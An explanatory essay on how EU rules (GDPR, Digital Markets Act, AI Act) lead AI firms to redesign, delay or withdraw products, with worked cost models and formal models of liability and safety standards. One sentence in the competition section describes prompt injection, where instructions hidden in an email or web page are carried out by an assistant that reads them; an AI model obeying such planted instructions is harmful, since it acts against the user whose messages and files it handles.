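# When AI rules lead firms to withdraw features rather than make them safer

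## What withdrawal, delay and redesign mean, and which laws are involved

A firm whose AI product falls under a new rule can change the product to comply, or keep it out of the market that the rule covers. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to sell an image generator in the EU if users can readily use it to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows a maker to keep its generator on sale if it builds in adequate safeguards, such as filters on users' requests and on the images produced. Apple took the other course under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would go without Siri AI, the company's new assistant.

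Withdrawal means keeping a product or feature out of a market because of a rule, whether the firm removes it, blocks access to it or never launches it there. Delay means launching it later in one market than in another. Redesign means changing the product, its data or its safeguards so that the firm can offer it under the rule.

Lawmakers who write a safety rule usually want firms to redesign the product. Withdrawal ends any harm the product was doing in that market, but it also ends the benefits, and people may switch to a worse substitute. It therefore matters when firms withdraw, whether people are safer when they do, and which kinds of rule make redesign more likely.

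### From redesign to exit

The mildest response is to redesign the product once and sell the new version everywhere. Marking AI-generated images is a likely example. EU law has required machine-readable marks on new systems' output since August 2026, and a firm that has built marking into its generator has little reason to remove it for American users. More than 180 organisations had signed the code of practice on labelling AI content by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, but it suggests that many firms expect to comply and stay in the EU market.

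A firm can also redesign a feature for one market and leave the original unchanged elsewhere, but it then has to pay to build and maintain a second version.

A delay can affect only some of a product's users. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, records that the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model reached the EU 71 days after the US. Software developers in the EU, who use the model through a programming interface, got it on the same day as those in the US. A delay can also be impossible to tell from a withdrawal until the product launches. Apple's headline calls Siri AI "delayed", for example, but the text below it gives no launch date.

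Removing a single function is harder to classify. If a firm changes its image generator so that it can no longer undress a stranger in a photograph, the product loses a function, but the law requires that change, so it counts as a redesign. If the firm instead switches off all editing of photographs of people for its EU customers, it has withdrawn a feature, though not the whole product, because those customers also lose uses that the new ban leaves lawful, such as virtual clothes fitting and medical simulations made with the patient's consent.

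Geoblocking goes further. The firm refuses access to users based on their location, while the product runs normally elsewhere. The last form is exit, in which the firm closes the whole service in that market, including for existing customers. Firms do not always make this choice themselves, because the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises many AI products, can order a firm to withdraw or recall a system.

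### Launches that never happen

When a firm removes a feature, researchers know the date and who had the feature the day before, and they may have figures for use before and after. A launch that never happens leaves no such evidence, so they have to estimate what would have arrived and when, usually by comparison with another country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* uses the US for this comparison. It lists 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, identifies which ones reached the EU and the UK late or not at all, and assigns each gap a likely cause based on public sources. The paper describes these assignments as tentative.

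Comparing US and European launch dates can miss withdrawals. If a firm dropped a product at the planning stage because of a European rule and never launched it in the US either, there is no US date to compare. The method can also wrongly count a gap between launch dates as a withdrawal, since the gap may have nothing to do with law. In nine of the 68 late or missing releases, the main cause appeared to be something else, such as scarce computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. Firms' own explanations are of limited help, because a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it for a missing feature, and outsiders can rarely check.

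### What the three laws require

Euronews (2026) reported that technology companies most often cite EU data protection law, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act when a launch is late. These laws have quite different purposes.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has applied since May 2018 and governs the use of personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. A firm needs one of six legal grounds to process such data. The best known is consent, but AI developers often rely on a "legitimate interest" of their own that the person's rights do not override. The firm must also collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than that purpose needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and be able to show that it does all this. Data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sex life may not be processed unless a listed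 exception applies. Several of these duties are hard to meet when a language model is trained on a large part of the web, because the pages contain names and medical histories, the people concerned never agreed to the training, and the developer cannot easily correct or delete a single fact inside a finished model.

The GDPR reaches firms outside the Union if they offer goods or services to people inside it or monitor their behaviour there. A foreign firm with no European office can easily avoid the law by turning European visitors away. This is harder for a firm with an office in the Union, because the law covers any processing connected with that office's activities, even if the computers are on another continent. Article 83 sets the top fine at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and half those figures for breaches such as poor record-keeping. All of these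 duties apply in December 2026.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, is a competition law. It binds only "gatekeepers", the very large platforms, such as Apple's and Google's, that the Commission has designated because so many businesses depend on them to reach customers. Among other things, a gatekeeper must let rival products work with its operating system on the same terms as its own, and may not rank its own services above those of competitors. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated offence. These duties have bound the first designated firms since March 2024 and apply in full in December 2026. The DMA does not ban any AI feature, but it attaches a duty to share. For features built into an operating system, that duty begins when the gatekeeper offers the feature in the EU, so withholding the feature there is one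 way to avoid the duty.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI directly and sorts systems by risk. According to Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), minimal-risk systems face little oversight, and users of limited-risk systems must be told something about what they are using. High-risk systems, such as those employers use to make hiring decisions, must meet requirements on risk management and data quality and pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. The Act bans a short list of uses, including social scoring and manipulation that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

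A separate set of duties applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. These providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the Act covers firms that place AI on the EU market and firms whose systems' output is used there, so moving servers abroad does not exempt a firm.

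Only part of the AI Act applies in December 2026, because its duties start on different dates and the July 2026 amendment postponed those for high-risk systems. The table lists the start dates and maximum fines. The fines come from Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) and, for general-purpose models, from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| AI Act duty | Applies from | Maximum fine (share of worldwide turnover) |
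|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025; the Commission has enforced them since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling users they face a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
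| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

Firms that already have a high-risk system on sale when those duties begin need not comply until they make a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For most older systems, then, a significant redesign triggers the full set of duties.

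The maximum fines affect large and small firms very differently. A company with €100 billion in turnover faces a ceiling of €4 billion under the GDPR, €10 billion for a first offence under the DMA and €3 billion for breaching most AI Act duties. For a company with €10 million in turnover, the GDPR ceiling is still €20 million, twice its yearly revenue, because the GDPR applies the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. The AI Act generally applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized firms, so the same company's ceiling is €300,000 for most duties. The European Union's amendment extended this relief to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" firms, except where they break one of the bans. Regulators must keep actual fines proportionate, but a small firm still has more reason to worry about fines under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

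### Safety, privacy and competition

Only the AI Act has safety as a declared aim, alongside the protection of health and fundamental rights. Even so, not all of its requirements serve safety. The copyright policy it requires, for example, protects authors and publishers but does not make the model safer for the person using it. The GDPR protects people's rights over their data, and security is one of its principles. The European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act* summarises the DMA's goals as fair and open digital markets that foster innovation, competitive prices and choice for users.

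A feature withheld because of the DMA is weak evidence about how firms respond to safety rules, since the firm was responding to a requirement to open its platform to rivals. Much of the other evidence also involves laws that are not safety rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* identifies data protection law as the main legal barrier behind models that arrived late or not at all, and reports no strong evidence that the AI Act had held back any models by May 2026.

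Safety in the broad sense includes privacy and security as well as protection from physical harm, because people are also harmed when their medical history leaks or a criminal takes control of their phone. A product can improve in one of these three areas while getting worse in another.

To test a hiring system for bias against an ethnic group, the developer needs to know which applicants belong to that group, but the GDPR generally prohibits using such data. The AI Act makes a narrow exception, which takes a little privacy from applicants in return for a better chance of fair treatment. The developer may use the data only if alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once the bias is corrected.

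Image generators raise a similar difficulty. The amended AI Act suggests abuse detection as one safeguard against sexual deepfakes, which in practice means that providers monitor what their users type and make. The amendment tells providers to do this in full compliance with privacy law, but leaves them to work out how much monitoring that law allows.

Competition rules can also conflict with security. Apple argues that the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant access to users' messages and files, and the power to act on them, without adequate protection. Apple has an obvious commercial interest in that argument, and the DMA does allow a gatekeeper to take necessary and proportionate measures to protect its operating system. But the danger is real, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an assistant that reads them may carry them out.

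## How a firm chooses between redesign, delay and withdrawal

A firm facing one of these laws can compare what its product would earn in the region with what it would cost to comply. A simple version of the comparison needs five quantities:

- *R*, the revenue the product would bring in from the region over its remaining life, after running costs, if the regulator accepts the redesign. For a free feature this means the phones or subscriptions it helps to sell.
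- *C*, the retrofit cost, which is the cost of bringing the product into line with the rule.
- *p*, the probability that the regulator accepts the redesign.
- *F*, the penalty if the regulator rejects it.
- *W*, the value of waiting, which is what the firm can expect to earn if it holds the product back until it knows more and decides then.

Redesigning and launching now is worth, on average,

*pR* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*F*

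The firm redesigns if this sum is positive and greater than *W*. If *W* is positive and larger, the firm delays. If neither is positive, it withdraws. It could also ignore the rule and risk the penalty, which is tempting where the regulator rarely enforces the rule.

None of the five quantities measures how dangerous the product is. Danger affects the firm's choice only if it makes rejection more likely, the fine larger, the redesign more expensive or the product harder to sell. Firms can therefore withdraw a harmless product that earns little and keep selling a riskier one that earns a lot.

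### Why small products go first

Much of the retrofit cost is fixed, because documenting or retraining a model takes roughly the same work whether it has ten thousand European users or ten million. If a redesign costs €8 million and the feature has four years left to recover that, it must bring in more than €2 million a year. If it would bring in less, the firm withdraws it, even when the regulator is certain to approve the redesign. Only revenue from the region covered by the rule counts, so a product with a huge American audience can still earn too little in Europe to justify the redesign.

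Costs that grow with the number of users, by contrast, reduce *R* and push products that earn little per user out of the market, however many users they have. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the example of content moderation, for which Facebook reportedly employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people in 2021. The AI Act requires human oversight and monitoring after launch for high-risk systems, and both may also need more staff as customers are added.

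Fines can make large firms more cautious than small ones, because the maximum fine depends on the whole company's turnover, not on what the feature earns. Under the AI Act, a company with €100 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €3 billion. A 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €30 million, nearly twice the revenue of a feature that would earn €16 million over its life. The real risk is probably much smaller, but a large firm may still drop a marginal feature that a start-up would launch.

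### Products on sale and products not yet launched

A product already on sale faces an easier test than one still being planned. The developer of a planned app has to guess its revenue and weigh that guess against the full cost of development. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns and has already paid to build it, so they only have to weigh those earnings against the cost of compliance. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses conditions of this form to analyse how the EU's data protection law affected mobile apps.

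Suppose an app costs €100,000 to build, and a new rule adds €20,000 in compliance costs and reduces revenue by €10,000. A developer will keep an existing app if its remaining revenue would have been more than €30,000 without the rule. A new app is worth building only if the developer expects it to earn more than €130,000 before subtracting the revenue lost to the rule. A developer would therefore keep an existing app that would have earned €80,000, but would not build a new one with the same expected revenue. Developers can cancel planned apps as soon as lawmakers announce the rule, but have no reason to withdraw existing ones until it takes effect.

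An AI feature that has launched in the US but not in Europe falls somewhere between the two. The firm has already paid for most of the development, but it still has to predict European revenue, using US sales as a guide.

Existing products lose much of their advantage when compliance requires changing the system's foundations, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". For example, a requirement to use more representative data may force the developer to collect new data and retrain the model, which can cost nearly as much as starting over. By contrast, telling users that they are talking to a chatbot takes one line of text. A developer that knows about a requirement before training begins can often meet it for much less than one that learns of it afterwards.

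### How uncertainty turns a launch into a delay

Suppose a feature could earn €4 million a year for the next four years, but only after a redesign costing €8 million. If the regulator is sure to accept the redesign, the firm should go ahead at once. It earns €16 million, spends €8 million and keeps €8 million. (This ignores interest, which would make later revenue worth a little less.)

Now suppose there is only a 60% chance of acceptance, and that rejection means no revenue and a €10 million penalty. Expected revenue falls to €9.6 million, and the expected penalty is €4 million. The redesign still costs €8 million, so launching now has an expected loss of €2.4 million.

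The firm could instead wait a year for a ruling and pay for the redesign only if the ruling is favourable. It would lose the first year's revenue. A favourable ruling would leave three years of sales worth €12 million, or €4 million after the redesign, and a 60% chance of €4 million is worth €2.4 million. An unfavourable ruling would cost nothing. The firm therefore waits, and because the redesign costs €8 million in every case, uncertainty about the ruling is the only reason for the delay.

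The table varies the numbers. Amounts are in millions of euros, and the ruling always takes one year.

| Chance of acceptance | Revenue per year | Redesign cost | Penalty | Redesign now | Wait for ruling, then redesign if accepted | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 8 | 10 | +8 | +4 | Redesign |
| 90% | 4 | 8 | 10 | +5.4 | +3.6 | Redesign |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 10 | +1.5 | +3 | Delay |
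| 60% | 4 | 8 | 10 | −2.4 | +2.4 | Delay |
| 60% | 4 | 8 | 0 | +1.6 | +2.4 | Delay |
| 60% | 4 | 13 | 10 | −7.4 | −0.6 | Withdrawal |
| 100% | 2.5 | 8 | 10 | +2 | −0.5 | Redesign |
| 60% | 2.5 | 8 | 10 | −6 | −0.3 | Withdrawal |

At a 75% chance of acceptance, launching now would make money on average, but waiting would make more. The firm launches at once only when the chance is above about 82%. At a 60% chance, abolishing the penalty does not change the decision, because the firm would still lose the €8 million spent on the redesign if the regulator rejected it.

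In the last two rows, the same uncertainty leads the firm to withdraw the feature. A feature that earns €2.5 million a year is worth redesigning if acceptance is certain. If the firm has to wait a year to find out, the redesign would lose money even after a favourable ruling, because three years of revenue would bring in only €7.5 million against a cost of €8 million.

A slow ruling can also lead the firm to withdraw the more profitable feature. Each year of waiting costs the firm €2.4 million on average, so a two-year wait reduces the feature's expected profit to zero, and a longer one means withdrawal. If the regulator gives its view only on products already on the market, the firm learns nothing by waiting and has to choose between launching at an expected loss of €2.4 million and staying out.

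This way of thinking comes from the economics of investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, building immediately would be better, because the lost year of sales would then outweigh the risk of a bad investment.

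Pindyck's result requires that the firm cannot get its money back and that it can invest later instead of now. The effect can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports simulations in which, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

A firm often can't recover what it spends on redesigning an AI product, but it can often postpone the spending. It can't resell the documentation or retraining it paid for to satisfy one region's regulator, although it recovers some of the cost if it can sell the redesigned version elsewhere. The risk of waiting depends on competition. A chatbot company whose rivals are a few months behind may lose customers permanently by launching late. The maker of a phone's operating system risks less, since few people will replace their phone to get one new feature.

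Pindyck concludes that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives. By the same logic, postponing a rule can encourage firms to wait. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which gave firms more time, but any firm that had already redesigned had spent money sooner than it needed to. Other firms may now wait in case the dates move again.

### Cutting off one market

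The comparison so far has valued withdrawal at zero, but a firm may have to pay to keep a product out of one region. For online services this usually costs little. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that a good-faith effort to identify European customers, such as checking their IP addresses, would satisfy the AI Act. The cost would rise if regulators punished firms for every European who still gained access.

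Making separate versions for different markets can be much harder for other products. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, describes American farmers who would like to grow genetically modified crops for the US and conventional ones for Europe. They would need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, and would have to stop pollen drifting between the fields. Some grow only varieties that the EU has approved. Film distributors, by contrast, could easily separate their markets by putting region codes on DVDs.

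If a firm can separate its European users, it can more easily withdraw a feature from Europe, but it can also more easily run a different version there. After a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to restrict its Autopilot system in the EU and left cars elsewhere unchanged. A similar update could turn off a feature in Europe or add a filter there. Which option is cheaper depends on the change required. A firm can add a label or a filter for one region at little cost, but if it has to train a model on different data, it is building a second product.

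### One version or two

A firm that stays in a market with a strict rule has to decide whether to sell the compliant version everywhere. Doing so spreads the rule without any other country adopting it. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave this process its name. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) lists five conditions for it: a large consumer market, regulators able to enforce the rules, the political will to set strict rules, a target that cannot move away, and a product that is hard to divide between markets. Consumers meet the fourth condition because they do not move abroad to get a better app. The fifth explains most of the difference between firms that follow one rule worldwide and firms that do not.

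Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to AI in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. In their account, a firm first decides whether to stay in the EU and then whether to sell one version or two. Selling the compliant version everywhere saves the cost of maintaining a second product. The firm has to weigh that saving against the running costs of compliance outside Europe and any revenue it loses because customers there like the compliant version less.

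The worked example can show how the second decision affects the first. Suppose the regulator is certain to accept the redesign, so the firm stands to make €8 million in Europe, and the feature also earns €64 million elsewhere. Europe accounts for 20% of revenue, within the range of estimates for the EU's share of the AI market that Siegmann and Anderljung collected. Running a separate European version costs €3 million. If the redesign would put off few customers elsewhere and reduce revenue there by 2%, or about €1.3 million, the firm sells the redesigned version worldwide. If the reduction would be 10%, or €6.4 million, the firm keeps two versions.

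Now suppose a separate version for Europe needs its own training run and costs €10 million, while selling the redesigned version worldwide would lose the firm 20% of its revenue elsewhere, or €12.8 million. Both options cost more than the €8 million the firm would make in Europe, so it withdraws. When a product is hard to split into regional versions, a firm can therefore end up applying one region's rule worldwide or withdrawing the product from that region. Its choice depends largely on how much customers elsewhere dislike the change.

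The record so far fits this reasoning fairly well. Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) notes that Apple was dropping its own iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger. Making two kinds of phone is expensive, and a standard socket is no worse for buyers elsewhere. After an EU competition case, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, but only for the EU. Meta responded to the GDPR with paid versions of Facebook and Instagram, which it likewise kept inside Europe. These software and pricing changes are cheap to confine to one region, and most customers elsewhere had not asked for them.

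Bradford argues that businesses rarely choose to give up the European market, but gives an exception. An EU directive on recycling old vehicles had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars there, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers with large European sales adapted. Competition Policy International adds that a digital firm has even less reason to leave than a manufacturer, which can ship unsold goods to another country. A digital service can usually take on customers everywhere at once, so it can't replace lost European revenue by selling more elsewhere. Europe supplied 22% of Meta's revenue and 24% of Apple's, according to the companies' annual reports.

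This is a good argument against leaving Europe, but a much weaker one against withholding a single feature. If Apple launches an iPhone in Europe without one of its AI functions, it risks only the sales that depend on that function, which may be few, rather than 24% of its revenue. The point about diverting sales also applies less well to AI than to older software, because every answer from a large model uses computing power. A firm short of computing power can use what it saves in Europe to serve customers elsewhere.

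Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected the AI Act to spread in part, for example through medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They also thought some firms would launch elsewhere first and pay for European compliance later, which is the delay predicted in the worked example.

### Withdrawal as a bargaining move

A firm may also withdraw a product that it could profitably redesign, hoping the regulator will change the rule. The feature would yield €8 million if the firm redesigned it at once and acceptance was certain, but the firm could hold it back for a year. If the regulator then gives in, the firm earns €12 million over the remaining three years and never pays for the redesign. If the regulator stands firm, the firm redesigns the feature and makes €4 million. Holding out is the more profitable choice on average if the chance of a concession is above 50%. If a concession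 would also save the firm €32 million on other products or in other countries, a chance above 10% is enough. Large firms with many products therefore have the most to gain from this tactic, and regulators are also most likely to listen to them.

Political scientists have studied this kind of pressure in other industries. In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) argue that campaign donations and lobbying receive too much attention compared with the power of large banks and corporations over the economy. Farrell and Newman add in *Structuring Power* that a firm's power over a government depends on the firm's options for leaving, and that governments can change those options by extending the reach of their own laws or influencing the rules elsewhere. If several large markets adopt the same AI rule, a firm can use one redesign in all of them,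 and its threat to leave any one becomes less believable.

The clearest case concerns a law about payments, not safety. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a proposed code that would make platforms pay publishers, with an arbitration panel setting the price if they could not agree. The government offered amendments within days, and Facebook said it would restore news. PBS reported that platforms would get a month's notice before the code applied to them, giving them more time to reach their own agreements. CJR considered a different concession more important, one that let Facebook sign bulk deals with publishers rather than pay for every item its users shared. Google faced the same code and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *News Media Bargaining Code*, negotiated with publishers instead.

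Facebook's return after the amendments does not prove that it was bargaining, because a firm with a genuine cost problem would also come back once the government had reduced the cost. The size of the concession is more informative. A firm that says a rule will cost it €50 million and returns for a change worth €1 million was probably exaggerating. The Australian case is ambiguous by that standard, because bulk deals may have limited Facebook's costs considerably. The block also hit many websites that were not news organisations. *How Meta Extorted Australia*, a briefing by the advocacy group Reset.Tech, relies on whistleblowers who allege that Facebook's conduct was a negotiating tactic, but a badly designed filter could have had the same result.

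The best sign that a firm was bargaining is that it returns with the same product when the rule has not changed and no ruling has clarified it. Its costs are the same as when it left, so they cannot have kept it out. If the firm stays away after the rule is final and there is nothing left to negotiate, the cost is probably real. Withdrawals by small developers are also better evidence of cost, because they cannot expect a government to rewrite a law to get their apps back. One developer surveyed by Janßen and colleagues had removed several small apps because the legal position under the GDPR was unclear.

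A threat to withdraw is weaker evidence than a withdrawal, because a firm gives up almost nothing by making a threat. The Next Web's *Tech lords threatening to pull services should stop crying wolf* (2023) recounts that in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. The Act was still a draft, so OpenAI had something to gain by objecting. That same week, the company said it had no plans to leave.

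Yahoo backed down when the rule was already fixed. In 2000 a French court ordered it to remove Nazi memorabilia, which is illegal to sell in France. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) reports that Yahoo founder Jerry Yang called filtering visitors by nationality "very naïve". Yahoo took the items down once it faced considerable fines. Yang may have been right that filtering was difficult at the time, but Yahoo could obey the order without it.

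## Formal models of safety standards and exit in AI markets

A firm can reduce the harm it causes by taking more care or by doing less of the harmful activity. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) treats these as separate decisions. A driver takes care by slowing down near pedestrians, and reduces the activity by driving fewer miles. For an AI product, testing and filters are forms of care, and the activity level is how much people use it. A firm takes more care when it redesigns the product to be safer, and reduces the activity level to zero when it withdraws the product.

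Accident law has two main rules. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the court's standard. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. A careful driver owes nothing for an accident under a negligence rule, so liability gives the driver no reason to skip even an unimportant trip. Under strict liability, the driver has to weigh the value of each trip against the harm it may cause.

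Suppose customers would pay at most €5 million a year for an AI feature. Careful design costs €2 million, and even the careful version does €4 million of harm to people who don't use it. Under a negligence rule, the firm takes care, earns €3 million and stays in the market. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm and would lose €1 million, so it withdraws. By Shavell's measure, withdrawal is the right outcome because the feature costs society €6 million and is worth at most €5 million, so a rule that never causes a withdrawal may be too lenient.

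The two rules differ less when the victims are the firm's own customers. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know the risk that remains in a clean restaurant will eat out less, even if the restaurant owes them nothing. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. A negligence rule is therefore weakest where AI harms outsiders, such as the people shown in sexual deepfakes, or where users think a product is safer than it is.

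Courts could include the activity level in their standard of care, but they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how many questions a chatbot ought to answer. They also tend to reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are uncommon, so a chatbot with millions of users would probably not qualify. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

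### Standards that a firm cannot pay its way out of

A firm that falls short of a negligence standard can stay in business and compensate its victims, while one that falls short of a regulatory standard may have to stop selling. Shavell (2006), in *Do Excessive Legal Standards Discourage Desirable Activity?*, analyzes the consequences of this difference when the standard is too strict.

Suppose the best precautions cost €4 per user and leave €3 of expected harm, for the lowest possible total of €7. If a court demands precautions costing €6, the firm will take them, because spending €4 and paying €3 in damages would cost more. If the court demands €10, the firm will spend €4, be found negligent when harm occurs and pay the damages. But if a regulator makes the €10 precautions a condition of sale, the firm has to spend €10 or leave. A customer willing to pay up to €8 would then go unserved,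 although serving that customer with the €4 precautions would have cost society only €7.

In general, a mandatory standard reduces an activity too far only if meeting it costs more than

*x* + *h*

where *x* is the cost of the best precautions and *h* is the harm that remains after them, both per unit of activity. A standard that costs between €4 and €7 is stricter than it should be, yet the firm still does too much business, because it pays nothing for the remaining harm. The negligence result requires damages to equal the harm. If courts add punitive damages, an excessive negligence standard might drive firms out too.

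The AI Act lets firms sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet its requirements, so those requirements could in principle drive every firm out of a market in a way that an ordinary negligence rule would not.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

Shavell's firm controls the whole product. Many AI products pass through two firms, one that trains a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between a model maker and a specialist:

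1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the model maker, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The model maker brings the model to some level of safety, or stays out.
4. The specialist raises the safety level further, leaves it unchanged, or stays out.
5. The firms divide the revenue. If either stayed out, both get zero.

In the simplest version safety is the product's only attribute, and customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes. If *g* is the level the model maker reaches, *f* is the final level and *d* is the model maker's share of revenue, the profits are

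Model maker: *df* − *g*²

Specialist: (1 − *d*)*f* − (*f* − *g*)²

With no regulation and an equal split, the model maker brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each earns about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than the product's current level. The model maker then knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the model maker does no safety work. It therefore does none and still collects half of almost the same revenue. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even, and final safety falls to 0.49.

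The table applies the same formulas to other standards, keeping the equal split.

| Standard for model maker | Standard for specialist | Model maker's safety level | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
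| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | Above 2 | – | No product | 0 | 0 |

A standard below 0.375 changes nothing. A standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety by up to a quarter. Above 0.5, the model maker has to do some safety work again, because otherwise the specialist would lose money and leave. Above 2, the cost of compliance exceeds total revenue, so no way of splitting that revenue can keep both firms in the market.

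In Laufer and colleagues' own calculation for the 0.49 standard, the firms negotiate their revenue split after hearing the rule. The model maker ends up with about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, but final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, any split that gives both firms some revenue has some weak standard on the specialist that will backfire. The range of harmful standards is wider when the model maker takes a larger share.

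Safety standards on both firms can leave everyone better off. With standards of 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. The firms could not have reached this result by a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it had agreed, whereas the law makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms call for regulation.

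They also give an example with one model maker and three specialists, in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. A safety standard of 1.2 for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers the combined safety of all three. Regulating the model maker alone improves all three slightly. Standards of 0.8 for the model maker and 1.2 for the specialists keep that improvement and make the least safe product safer still, with no loss of performance. The scale is arbitrary, so these numbers can't be turned into legal requirements. Performance can suffer in other versions of the game, where working on safety makes performance more expensive to improve.

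The EU has mostly avoided imposing a standard only on the specialists, which backfires, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started before its duties for high-risk systems.

### When a strict standard empties the market

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model maker that serves several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model maker first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add and chooses how much to sell. The model maker's profit is the fees minus its computing and safety costs. Each agency's profit is its sales revenue minus production costs, the fee, its own safety spending and the cost of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation.

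Weak standards do not backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The downstream firms also behave differently in the two models. Without a standard, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so if the model maker does less, the final product is less safe and earns less. A standard forces the specialist to fill the gap, which removes that penalty. Tsoy's agencies have a target level of safety and fill the gap even without a standard, so a standard below their target gives the model maker no new opportunity to cut back.

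Strict standards can drive firms out in either model. In Tsoy's, an agency is willing to use the chatbot only if

*V* − *H* − *S* ≥ 0

Here *V* is the extra profit the agency would make from a perfectly safe model, after computing costs. *H* is the cost of the accidents that remain at the required level of safety, and *S* is what the agency must spend to reach that level from where the model maker stopped. The fee has to come out of what remains after subtracting *H* and *S* from *V*. The model maker's share of this surplus, added up over all the agencies, must also cover its own safety spending.

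Suppose ten agencies would each gain €100,000 from a perfectly safe chatbot. If a downstream standard requires each agency to spend €95,000 on extra safety work, and accidents still cost each one €10,000, each would lose €5,000 by using the chatbot and would therefore refuse to use it.

Suppose instead that an upstream standard requires the model maker to spend €500,000, after which the agencies need no safety work of their own. Each agency would gain €90,000, for a total of €900,000. If the model maker gets half of this in fees, it would receive €450,000 and lose €50,000, so it leaves the market, even though the chatbot was worth far more than the cost of making it safe. The agencies would all be better off if each paid another €6,000, but they negotiate separately, and only after the model maker has chosen its safety spending.

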